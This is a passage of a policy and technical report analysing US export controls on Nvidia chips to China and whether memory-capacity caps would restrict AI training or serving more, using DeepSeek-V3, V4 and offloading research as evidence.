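Training speed depends mainly on computing power, and it takes 6.7 H20s to match the computing power of one H100. IFP cites an estimate that Tencent's model Hunyuan-Large took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, a developer would need about 1,700 H100s or about 11,400 H20s to finish that training run in 60 days, so using H20s would make the run more expensive but still possible.

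IFP argued in April 2025 that Tencent had probably done something like this. It cites a copy of Tencent's public code for Hunyuan-Large, which mentions H20s, and an independent analysis of how Tencent trained the model. But the instructions in the code cover only fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data.

The rest of IFP's case relies on a US supercomputer rule, which bars exports of certain chips to China for any cluster that can do 200 million billion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed and, by IFP's estimate, would fit into about 15,300 cubic feet. If Tencent had stayed below 2,700 chips, the training would have taken four to nine months. IFP thought this implausibly slow and concluded that Tencent probably had a larger cluster.

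Tencent has not disclosed how long the training took. There is good evidence that it used H20s for some fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that it computed the model's original weights on them. Memory would not have been an obstacle in either case. Even 2,700 H20s hold about 259 TB, nearly six times the training state of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model from 2026.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

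IFP's main concern was an order for H20s from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, reportedly worth at least $16 billion. At about $12,000 each, that would buy around 1.3 million chips. The three companies would have had to divide these among about 500 clusters to keep each one below the supercomputer threshold, but operators normally build large clusters because they are more efficient. IFP urged BIS to send Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export.

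The government did this in the same month, when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. The H20 complied with every limit on computing power, so the government restricted it based on the features that made it good at serving.

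The letter applied to only one company, but IFP had also proposed two lasting changes to the rules. BIS could require a licence for any data-centre chip packaged with HBM if that HBM already needed a licence when sold on its own, which would close the gap in the December 2024 rule. Alternatively, BIS could add memory bandwidth to the limits on finished chips. IFP considered this more flexible because BIS could adjust the threshold as chips improved.

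The US later approved H20 exports in limited quantities. By October 2025, Chinese regulators had banned companies from buying the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 matches the H100's computing power and has more and faster memory, so it is strong at both training and serving. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January.

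Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. Total DRAM bandwidth is the speed at which the processor exchanges data with all its working memory, both HBM in the same package and memory outside it. The H200 is at about three quarters of each limit. Nvidia's B200, at 8,000 GB a second, exceeds the bandwidth limit.

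The TPP limit rules out the B30A, a different chip that Nvidia proposed to sell to China. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A. This implies that the B30A has about 4 TB a second, the same as the H20. But IFP estimates that the B30A has more than 12 times the H20's computing power, or a TPP above 28,000.

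BIS set no limit on capacity, although exporters must report how much memory the package contains and an independent US laboratory must check the figure. A chip with five HBM3E stacks running at full standard speed would pass, with a bandwidth of about 6,140 GB a second and a capacity of 120 GB or 180 GB, depending on the height of the stacks. A chip with eight of the taller stacks, each slowed to 800 GB a second, would also pass, with 288 GB. Like the HBM threshold of 2024, the rule favours large memory over fast memory.

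The other conditions concern supply and customers:

- The product must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- Exports may not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- The buyer must screen its customers and keep military users out, including those who connect remotely.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass on model weights trained on them to users the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

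The first condition seems to rule out another H20 under this policy, because a chip that Nvidia makes only for China has no US sales, so half of its US sales is zero. The last condition is one of the few places where the US rules treat training differently from serving. It depends on what customers do with the chip rather than on its memory.

### Licences and sales in late 2026

Few H200s have reached mainland China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that Washington had licensed more buyers but deliveries were negligible. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the first shipments to ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under Chinese import licences. Each company's US licence reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside the mainland.

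On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Chinese import policy has therefore held back sales at least as much as the US limits on TPP and bandwidth.

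The US rule on remote access, which took effect two days after Kress's announcement, again counts only computing power. Its threshold of 12 million units of TPP applies to the combined total of linked data centres (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). About 5,070 H20s would reach that total, compared with 760 H100s, and the H20s would together have eight times the memory capacity and bandwidth. The H20 may not count, because it is below the thresholds for controlled chips, but the comparison would hold for any chip of similar design. A limit on TPP therefore gives a data centre much more room for serving than for training.

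### The dispute over selling serving chips

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November 2026, argued for years that the US should not abandon the Chinese market. In April he called doing so "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the January rule in a BIS press release, arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. A related argument is that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and that these sales will help Huawei improve.

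IFP and McGuire both reply that Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace Nvidia. IFP estimated in October 2025 that China's HBM production in 2026 would supply only about 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer than three million chips have reached the mainland, but that does not affect his estimate of what three million would add.

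The main disagreement relevant to memory limits is over how much serving chips help develop new models. McGuire holds that training needs both high TPP and high memory bandwidth, while for serving, bandwidth often matters more than TPP. If serving only delivered finished models, a government worried about training could sell China chips like the H20 with little risk. A memory limit would then be the wrong tool for that government, because it would mostly restrict the use of existing models.

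Somala accepts that memory is the main constraint on serving, and estimates that GPUs use only about 10% of their computing power when they generate tokens, compared with 30% to 50% in training. He still wanted the US to ban the H20 because, he argues, serving capacity has become an input to training. Reasoning models generate examples for training the next model, and agents learn by reinforcement learning from attempts they generate. Automated research would use even more serving capacity. IFP makes the same argument, and considers the US controls out of date because officials wrote them when serving played a small part in developing frontier models.

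This argument is strong for reinforcement learning. A developer could generate attempts on H20s and use a smaller number of stronger chips for the backward passes. The H20s could be in different places, because the attempts do not depend on one another. Somala points out that many of China's large clusters are collections of scattered GPUs, which makes them poor for training a large model from scratch but adequate for serving. Clusters of fewer than 2,700 H20s would also stay below the supercomputer threshold.

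A memory limit that slowed reinforcement learning would also slow answers to ordinary users, because both depend on decode. The argument therefore does not support using such a limit to restrict training while leaving serving alone.

Model design also affects how useful a chip like the H20 is. Somala notes that DeepSeek's compression shrinks the KV cache by over 90%, which makes the speed of short and medium-length conversations depend more on computing power. This helps chips with strong processors more than it helps the H20. Memory remains the limit in very long conversations even with compression, and Somala expects reasoning models and agents to rely most on conversations of that length.

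## DeepSeek-V3: one model trained and served on the same kind of chip

DeepSeek has published how it trained and served DeepSeek-V3, in both cases on Nvidia's H800. This makes the model a useful test of a cap on memory capacity, because only the workload differs between training and serving. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The H800 has the same 80 GB of memory as the H100 but slower links to other chips.

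### The training run

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. The main training took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned it into an assistant took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours is about 57 days on the whole cluster. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.6 million, excluding DeepSeek's earlier research and test runs.

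DeepSeek engineers estimate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that training took about 250 billion operations per token. The main run therefore took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the estimate for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large.

### Memory use in training

By the rule of 16 bytes per weight, one copy of V3's training state would take 10.7 TB, or about 7% of the 164 TB of high-bandwidth memory on the cluster's 2,048 chips.

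A cluster this large usually holds more than one copy of the model. Each copy processes different text, and the copies combine their gradients at the end of every step. They can share a single optimizer state by each keeping a slice of it. With *R* copies, the memory needed in bytes, before activations, is

671 billion × (4R + 12),

where the 4 stands for a 2-byte weight and a 2-byte gradient, and the 12 for the optimizer state. Eight copies need 29.5 TB and sixteen need 51 TB.

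DeepSeek kept only two copies of the model. It divided the model's 61 layers into 16 consecutive groups, called pipeline stages, and spread each stage over 64 chips, so one copy occupied 1,024 chips. The formula gives 13.4 TB for two copies, about 8% of the cluster's memory.

The real layout probably took about three times as much, for two reasons. First, DeepSeek split the experts among the 64 chips of a stage but did not split the attention calculation, so each chip presumably held its layers' attention weights in full. Second, DeepSeek's pipeline method, DualPipe, sends text through the stages from both ends at once so that a chip can calculate for one direction while it exchanges data for the other. Every chip therefore has to hold two stages.

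The report gives the model's dimensions, from which one can estimate the memory used per chip. An expert has 44 million weights and the attention part of a layer has 187 million. For each of its layers, a chip holds the attention weights, 4 of the 256 experts and one further expert that every token uses. A chip with two stages therefore holds about 3.1 billion weights. DeepSeek stores gradients in 32 bits. If the working weights take 16 bits, weights and gradients together take about 19 GB. The chip's slice of the full-precision weights and Adam averages adds 2.6 GB, less than usual because DeepSeek keeps the averages in 16 bits instead of 32. The total is about 21 GB, or a quarter of the chip's memory.

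Activations probably took more than that. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, the standard formula gives about 1 GB per layer, leaving out the part of the attention calculation that takes little compute to redo. DualPipe keeps the activations of 17 batches on each chip, which comes to about 65 GB if a batch is one passage. DeepSeek stored many activations in 8 bits, which would bring the total closer to 32 GB. V3's design differs from the one the formula describes, so this is a rough estimate. It suggests that DeepSeek used most of the 80 GB, although it could have trained with less.

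### Training under a cap

The table covers a hypothetical rule that would have limited each of the 2,048 chips to 24, 16 or 8 GB of memory without limiting their computing power. The third column uses the formula above. The last two columns use the estimate for DeepSeek's own layout. The first of these is for its two copies of the model, and the second is for one copy spread over the whole cluster in 32 stages, which cuts the state from 21 GB to 12 GB per chip.

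| Memory per chip | Whole cluster | Copies that fit by the formula, before activations | Room per chip for activations, two copies | Room per chip for activations, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 164 TB | 58 | 59 GB | 68 GB |
| 24 GB | 49 TB | 15 | 3 GB | 12 GB |
| 16 GB | 33 TB | 9 | none | 4 GB |
| 8 GB | 16 TB | 3 | none | none |

A developer that had planned to run 16 copies of its model on 128 chips each could not fit them under a 24 GB cap, but could fit 8 copies on 256 chips each. DeepSeek would have had to make a similar change, from two copies to one.

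Spreading a copy of V3 over twice as many chips adds little communication. Most of V3's traffic comes from sending tokens to their experts. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, each token sends about 0.19 MB per layer, or 11 MB over the 58 layers that have experts. This amount depends on the number of tokens and experts and hardly at all on how many chips the experts occupy. Passing a token from one pipeline stage to the next takes only 14 KB, so 16 extra stages add about 2% to the traffic. A longer pipeline also leaves more chips idle while it fills and empties at each step, but a single copy processes twice as much text per step, so the share of time chips sit idle stays about the same.

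Communication takes longer if a developer spreads each layer's experts across more servers. An H800 can in practice send about 160 GB a second to other chips in its server, compared with 40 GB a second to chips in other servers. DeepSeek limited this slower traffic by allowing each token to use experts on at most 4 of the 8 servers that shared a layer. With 16 servers per layer and the same limit, each token would have a narrower choice of experts, which might make the model worse.

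Measurements on Huawei chips show that these overheads can be large. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, V3's successor with 1.6 trillion weights, on the Ascend 910C. The initial layout kept the training state and activations within each chip's memory, but communication took 52% of the chips' working time, including 19% for transfers between pipeline stages. After tuning, the system reached 34% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed, up from 12% with the published recipe, so software can recover much of the communication overhead.

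Under a 24 GB cap, DeepSeek would also have had to store fewer activations. Recomputing all of them would have cut the memory they need to about 4 GB per chip, well within the 12 GB available. Korthikanti and colleagues measured a 30 to 40% slowdown from full recomputation, which would have added about 17 to 23 days to the 57-day run. DeepSeek could have lost less time by storing some of the activations.

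At 16 GB, a single copy with full recomputation would leave no spare memory. DeepSeek would probably have had to split the attention calculation among several chips, which it avoided in training because the H800's links made it inefficient. At 8 GB, the state would not fit even then, and DeepSeek would have had to use more chips or keep part of the state in the servers' ordinary memory.

More chips would help under any of these caps, since each chip would hold less data. They would also add computing power and shorten the run, so the cap would do little to hinder training by a developer that can buy more chips.

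### How DeepSeek serves the model

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate groups of H800s. The smallest prefill group has 32 chips and the smallest decode group has 320. DeepSeek spreads the model out for speed, since it would fit on nine chips at 1 byte per weight. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that every chip stays busy if each one handles its own subset of experts and receives all the tokens meant for them. In a decode group, each chip holds one expert per layer, and 64 of the 320 hold either a spare copy of a busy expert or the expert that every token uses. Memory access limits decode, as the technical report confirms, so it helps that each chip has only one expert per layer to read.

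*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its service, gives figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. The figures cover V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

| DeepSeek's service over 24 hours | |
|---|---|
| Servers in use, average | 226.75 |
| Servers in use, peak | 278 |
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
| Input tokens whose KV cache was already on disk | 342 billion (56%) |
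| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Average speed for each user | 20 to 22 tokens a second |
| Average conversation length during decode | 4,989 tokens |
| Input tokens a second, per prefill server | 73,700 |
| Output tokens a second, per decode server | 14,800 |

The overview attributes the last two speeds to "each H800", but they must be for a server of eight. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives them per server, and the daily totals confirm it. Processing 608 billion input tokens at 73,700 tokens a second would occupy about 95 servers all day, and generating 168 billion output tokens at 14,800 tokens a second would occupy about 131. The total of about 227 servers matches the reported average.

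The service used 2,224 chips at its peak, more than the 2,048 that trained the model. The service averaged 43,500 chip-hours a day, so 64 days of serving used as many chip-hours as the training run.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports speeds of the same order from an independent test. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, a system of 96 H100s processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens a second per server. The two input speeds are not directly comparable, because DeepSeek's figure includes tokens it read from disk. The test also shows that good decode speeds do not require a group of 320 chips.

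### The compressed cache

V3 compresses its KV cache in the same way as DeepSeek-V2. With a separate key and value for each of its 128 attention heads, at 128 numbers each and 2 bytes per number, its 61 layers would take 4 MB per token. Instead, V3 stores one compressed list of 512 numbers per layer, from which it can rebuild every head's keys and values, and a further 64 numbers that encode the token's position. The cache per token is therefore

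61 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes,

or about 70 KB, one fifty-seventh of the uncompressed figure. Zhao and colleagues compare this with 328 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which both share keys and values between heads.

Compression also makes it practical to store caches on disk. When a user sends another message in a conversation, DeepSeek can load the cache for the earlier messages and skip their prefill. Over the 24 hours, DeepSeek read about 24 petabytes (24,000 TB) of cache from disk. With a cache as large as Llama's, it would have read 177 petabytes.

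The service figures suggest that each decode chip holds about 31 GB of cache. A server that generates 14,800 tokens a second, at about 21 per user, is serving about 700 conversations at once, or 88 per chip. An average conversation of 4,989 tokens has a cache of 0.35 GB.

Model weights add at most about 8.5 GB per chip. One expert per layer takes 2.6 GB, and each chip's share of the attention weights takes 2.9 GB, because DeepSeek splits each copy among four chips. The remaining 3 GB is for the layers without experts and the vocabulary tables, if every chip holds them in full. Most of the memory used during decode therefore stores conversations.

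### Serving under a cap

The second column of the next table gives the minimum number of chips needed to hold V3's 671 GB of weights, leaving no memory for conversations. The other columns use DeepSeek's decode group of 320 chips and the 8.5 GB estimate.

| Memory per chip | Fewest chips for the weights | Cache room on each decode chip | Conversations of 4,989 tokens per group | Conversations of 128,000 tokens per group |
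|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 9 | 71.5 GB | 65,000 | 2,500 |
| 24 GB | 28 | 15.5 GB | 14,000 | 550 |
| 16 GB | 42 | 7.5 GB | 6,800 | 270 |
| 8 GB | 84 | none | none | none |

At DeepSeek's average load, a group of 320 chips served about 28,000 conversations at once. Under a 24 GB cap, the same number of chips could hold only half as many conversations, so DeepSeek would have needed twice as many decode chips to serve the same users at the same speed. Under a 16 GB cap, it would have needed four times as many. At 8 GB, it would have had to split the model into smaller pieces before it could serve anyone.

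These multiples are upper estimates, because a chip with fewer conversations finishes each round of tokens sooner. DeepSeek could use some of that speed to serve users in turns, but the network limits it. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a system with the H800's network connections could produce at most 67 tokens a second per user, even if computation took no time.

The table also omits bandwidth. One 24 GB HBM3E stack can deliver its whole contents about 50 times a second, more than twice the rate needed to serve 21 tokens a second. With a modern stack, a 24 GB cap would therefore reduce the number of conversations before it reduced the speed of each one.

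Limiting chips to 24 GB of memory would affect prefill less than decode. In DeepSeek's 32-chip prefill group, each chip holds about 30 GB of weights, so the group would have to grow. The weights would fit across 64 chips, and because computing power limits prefill, twice the chips could do about twice the work, so the number of prefill servers would stay roughly the same.

The minimum number of chips would burden small operators more than it does DeepSeek. Eight H800s hold 640 GB, slightly too little for V3's weights. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) describes tests of V3 on one server with eight H200s, which hold 1,128 GB. Under a cap of 24 GB per chip, the same job would take at least four eight-chip servers, and under an 8 GB cap at least eleven.

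Serving a single user takes much less hardware. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer GPU, can run the complete model at nearly 20 tokens a second. It uses software called KTransformers, which keeps most of the weights in ordinary memory. This works because only 37 billion weights are active for each token. DeepSeek's own service gave each user about the same speed, but it served about 700 users per decode server.

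### Which workload the caps affect more

A 24 GB memory cap would probably have affected serving more than training. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on the same 2,048 chips in at most 40% more time, not counting any extra communication. To serve the same users at the same speed, it would have needed about 131 more decode servers, making its whole service 58% larger. It would also have needed those servers for as long as people used the model, whereas the extra training time would have been needed only once.

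With a 16 GB cap, serving V3 would have taken nearly three times as many chips. Training would have needed a less efficient layout, though it is hard to estimate from published figures how much less efficient. At 8 GB, neither training nor serving would have run in the form DeepSeek used. The finished model would still have been easier to fit, since V3's weights take 84 chips, while the smallest possible training state takes more than 1,300.

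The result depends heavily on the length of conversations. If conversations had averaged 11,600 tokens, the caches of 88 users would have filled an 80 GB chip, and any cap would have reduced serving capacity. At 1,000 tokens, the caches would have needed only 6 GB per chip, and a 24 GB cap would have had almost no effect on decode and a larger effect on training.

The comparison also depends on how many chips a developer has. A university with a single server of eight H800s could not train V3, and a cap might make it harder for the university to train small models than to use them.

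### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek previewed V3's successor, V4, in April 2026. It comes in two versions, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, 13 billion of them active. Both can handle a million tokens at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes several changes that reduce the memory needed for serving.

The largest change is in attention. Most layers in V4 now merge groups of tokens into single cache entries instead of keeping one entry per token. One type of layer merges every 4 tokens, and another merges every 128. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because a new token usually depends most on recent ones. V4 stores most of the cache at 8 bits per value instead of 16.

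At a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is 10% of the size of the cache in DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of V3, and V4-Flash's is 7%. If V3.2 uses 70 KB per token, as V3 does, a million-token conversation takes about 7 GB on V4-Pro. The report also gives V4-Pro's cache as about 2% of the size of a common design's, which works out to 5 GB. By either estimate, V4-Pro needs less cache for a million tokens than V3 needs for 128,000.

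DeepSeek also stores V4's experts in 4-bit numbers. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many weights as V3, but they take up only about 0.8 TB, compared with 0.67 TB for V3's weights at 1 byte each. V4-Pro's weights would fit on 34 chips with 24 GB of memory each, and V4-Flash's would fit on seven.

Training benefits less from these changes. For most of the model, DeepSeek replaced Adam with an optimizer called Muon, which keeps one running average per weight instead of two. Under the usual accounting, this lowers the training state from 16 bytes per weight to 12, or from 25.6 TB to 19.2 TB for V4-Pro. That is 24 times the size of the finished model in 4-bit form, compared with 16 times for V3, whose weights took 1 byte each.

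A capacity cap is therefore more selective with V4 than with V3. If V4's cache were a tenth of V3's at short lengths too, the 31 GB of caches on a typical decode chip would shrink to about 3 GB, and a 24 GB chip would have plenty of room. The saving is probably smaller for short conversations, because the 128 uncompressed tokens make up more of the cache. Users may also have longer conversations now that the limit is higher, and a 24 GB chip has room for at most four conversations of a million tokens each, even with no weights on it.

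Sources disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote on the day of the preview that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports a narrower claim from Huawei, that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash. That claim leaves open what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The article adds that DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) reports that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown. DeepSeek's own report describes tests, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, of its method for spreading experts across chips, but those tests measured serving.

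The Shenzhen institute's work shows that Huawei chips can update all 1.6 trillion weights of V4-Pro, but the institute started from the finished model and specialised it for planning and scheduling problems, which takes far less computing than training from scratch. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) compared Huawei, Nvidia and AMD chips for serving and reported a hundredfold improvement in performance within 26 days. Gains that fast come from software, so early comparisons of how well these chips serve V4 are weak evidence about the effect of their memory.

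## Experiments in training with too little accelerator memory

The caps in the DeepSeek-V3 comparison are hypothetical, but engineers have spent years training models too large for their chips' fast memory, usually because they could not afford more chips. In most of their experiments, training continued after fast memory ran out, at a speed that depended on the amount of ordinary memory beside the chip and on the link between the two.

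### Sharding in three stages

Data parallelism, the simplest way to train on many chips, wastes memory by storing an identical copy of the full training state on every chip. For a model with 7.5 billion weights, each copy takes 120 GB, far more than the 32 GB on Nvidia's V100, the standard data-centre chip of 2019.

ZeRO, Microsoft's method from that year, removes the duplicates in three stages. Stage 1 shards the optimizer state, so each of *N* chips keeps it for only one *N*th of the weights. After the backward pass, each chip updates its share of the weights and sends the new values to the others.

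Stage 2 shards the gradients as well. As the backward pass produces each piece of the gradient, the chips send it to the one chip that will use it for an update, and the others delete their copies.

Stage 3 also shards the weights, so that no chip holds the whole model. Just before the chips compute a layer, those that store its parts send them to all the others. Each chip then computes the layer on its own text and discards the weights it received. This happens once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass.

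| What the chips shard | Bytes per weight on each of *N* chips | 7.5 billion weights, 64 chips | 1 trillion weights, 1,024 chips | Numbers sent per weight in each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 16,000 GB | 2 |
| Optimizer state | 4 + 12/*N* | 31.4 GB | 4,011 GB | 2 |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 2 + 14/*N* | 16.6 GB | 2,013 GB | 2 |
| Optimizer state, gradients and weights | 16/*N* | 1.9 GB | 15.6 GB | 3 |

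ZeRO's first two stages add no traffic over ordinary data parallelism, which sends each gradient out and the average back. ZeRO sends back the updated weight instead of the average.

Rajbhandari and colleagues ran only stages 1 and 2 of ZeRO in 2019 and calculated the effect of stage 3. On 400 V100s, a model of 100 billion weights ran at 38 trillion operations a second per chip, more than ten times the speed of the best existing software at that size. They could efficiently run models of up to 170 billion weights, compared with about 40 billion before. Microsoft also used ZeRO in a full training run to produce Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion weights and was the largest published language model of its day.

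Doubling the number of chips also more than doubled the training speed of a model with 60 billion weights, because each chip then held less of the state and had room for a larger batch. A memory cap would shrink batches and make each chip less efficient, even when the state still fits.

### Host memory and disk

Sharding requires many chips. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for training larger models on one, by moving part of the training state into the host computer's memory. What moves depends on how much arithmetic each part of a training step needs. The work in the forward and backward passes grows with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so it has to stay on the accelerator. The optimizer's work grows only with the number of weights, so an ordinary processor can handle it.

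The host therefore keeps the gradients and the 12 bytes of optimizer state, and runs the optimizer. The accelerator keeps only the 16-bit weights, which take up 2 of the 16 bytes per weight. In each step, the accelerator sends the host a 2-byte gradient for every weight and receives a 2-byte updated weight in return. Ren and colleagues showed that any scheme that moves a whole component of the state to the host must transfer at least this much data.

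On one V100 with 32 GB, offloading raised the largest trainable model from 1.4 billion weights to 13 billion. A 10-billion-weight model ran at 40 trillion operations a second with offloading, while the 1.4-billion-weight model reached 30 trillion without it. These speeds don't show how much offloading slows training, because the models differ in size. A test on larger clusters gives a better comparison because it ran the 10-billion-weight model both with offloading and with ZeRO's stage 2, which only shards the training state across chips. Stage 2 ran out of memory on 16 chips or fewer. Offloading was slightly faster on 32 chips, but stage 2 was faster on 64 and 128, where the state fitted in accelerator memory and offloading only added traffic. Offloading is therefore most useful to people with few chips.

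Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Infinity*, moved the weights out of the accelerator too, and used flash disks when host memory was full. This puts much more strain on the link. They estimated the share of time a chip spends computing, if it does not compute while data moves, as

efficiency = *I* × *B* / (*I* × *B* + *P*),

where *I* is the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves, *B* is the bandwidth of the link and *P* is the chip's speed when nothing holds it up. For weights and gradients, *I* equals the number of tokens in the chip's batch. A V100 that ran at 70 trillion operations a second on a batch of 1,024 tokens needed a link of about 70 GB a second to reach 50%. It could read host memory at only 12 GB a second, or 3 GB a second when all 16 chips in a server read at once.

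To solve this, each chip fetched a different part of each layer through its own link, and the chips then exchanged the parts over the much faster connections between them. The software also fetched later layers while the chips computed earlier ones, which avoided much of the remaining delay.

On one server with 16 V100s, ZeRO-Infinity ran a model with a trillion weights, while conventional sharding could not go beyond 20 billion. ZeRO-Infinity stored the training state, about 20 TB by the paper's accounting, on the server's 28 TB of disk. On 512 V100s, ZeRO-Infinity's largest model had 32 trillion weights, compared with about 650 billion for conventional sharding. At 500 billion weights, the two methods were almost equally fast.

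These experiments tested capacity and speed, and nobody finished training such a model. Host memory was too small for larger batches, which limited each chip to 43 trillion operations a second with 10 trillion weights and 34 trillion with 20 trillion weights. At the lower speed, one pass over 300 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3, would take the 20-trillion-weight model about 65 years on 512 chips.

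### Single chips in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's newer GH200 connects an H100-class accelerator with 96 GB of HBM to an ordinary processor with up to 480 GB of its own memory. The link between them carries 900 GB a second, counting both directions, about 14 times as much as the link in an ordinary server of the previous generation.

Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025) found in *SuperOffload* that older offloading software left the GH200's accelerator idle for 40 to 50% of each step, mostly waiting for the host to finish the optimizer's work. Their system starts updating weights before all the gradients have arrived, then checks the gradients and reverses the update if something is wrong. It also keeps the last part of the optimizer's work on the accelerator, so the host can finish the rest in time.

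With offloading, one GH200 could train a model of 25 billion weights, compared with 3.5 billion without it, and 16 could train 200 billion. The system ran about twice as fast as ZeRO-Offload on average. For models small enough to train entirely on the accelerator, it was also up to 67% faster than ordinary training, so better software was more useful for them than extra HBM would have been. The speedup came from moving the optimizer state off the accelerator, which freed room for activations that the chip would otherwise have had to recompute.

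Lian and colleagues also ran a 175-billion-weight model on 16 chips for 80,000 steps, and the error fell as expected. The system had to reverse only 93 updates after the first 1,000 steps. The run was unusually long for an offloading experiment but almost certainly much shorter than a full training run. At the speed they measured on a smaller model, 239 trillion operations per second per chip, 16 chips would need about 2.6 years to process GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

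*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) went further and kept nothing permanently on the accelerator. The host holds all the weights, gradients and averages. For each layer, the host sends the weights, the accelerator computes the layer, and the next layer's weights overwrite the old ones. The accelerator saves activations only every few layers. In the backward pass it fetches the weights again, recomputes the missing activations and sends each layer's gradients to the host, which runs the optimizer. Two buffers alternate, so one layer's weights arrive while the accelerator computes another. Removing the second buffer cut speed by 31%. Cerebras, which makes accelerators the size of a whole silicon wafer, sells systems that stream weights in a similar way.

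With this method, one H200 with 141 GB of HBM and 1.5 TB of host memory trained a mixture of experts with 120 billion weights. By the rule of 16 bytes per weight, its HBM alone could hold the training state for fewer than 9 billion. An RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory, trained a 14-billion-weight model on three passages of 8,192 tokens at a time. It processed 341 tokens a second, running at 21% of its rated speed.

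Streaming slows training when the model would have fitted in accelerator memory anyway. On a GH200, the smallest model in one series ran at 406 trillion operations a second with MegaTrain and 501 trillion with a standard PyTorch system. MegaTrain's speed fell by only 20% when Yuan and colleagues lengthened a model from 28 layers to 180, taking it from 7.6 billion weights to 43 billion.

*Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) gives three conditions for this kind of training. Host memory must hold the whole training state. The accelerator's memory must hold a few copies of the largest layer and some activations, however many layers the model has. The link between host and accelerator must deliver each layer in no more time than the accelerator takes to compute the previous one. Horizon-LM has the same lead author as MegaTrain and nearly the same design and results, so the two count as one piece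 of evidence.

That evidence has some weaknesses. In training a model with 14 billion weights, MegaTrain was 12 times as fast as ZeRO's stage 3 with offloading on an A100, an older data-centre chip, but only 1.84 times as fast on a GH200. This difference suggests that the comparison depends heavily on how well ZeRO suits each machine. The paper also gives two speeds for one test, 240 trillion operations a second in its table and 184 trillion in its text.

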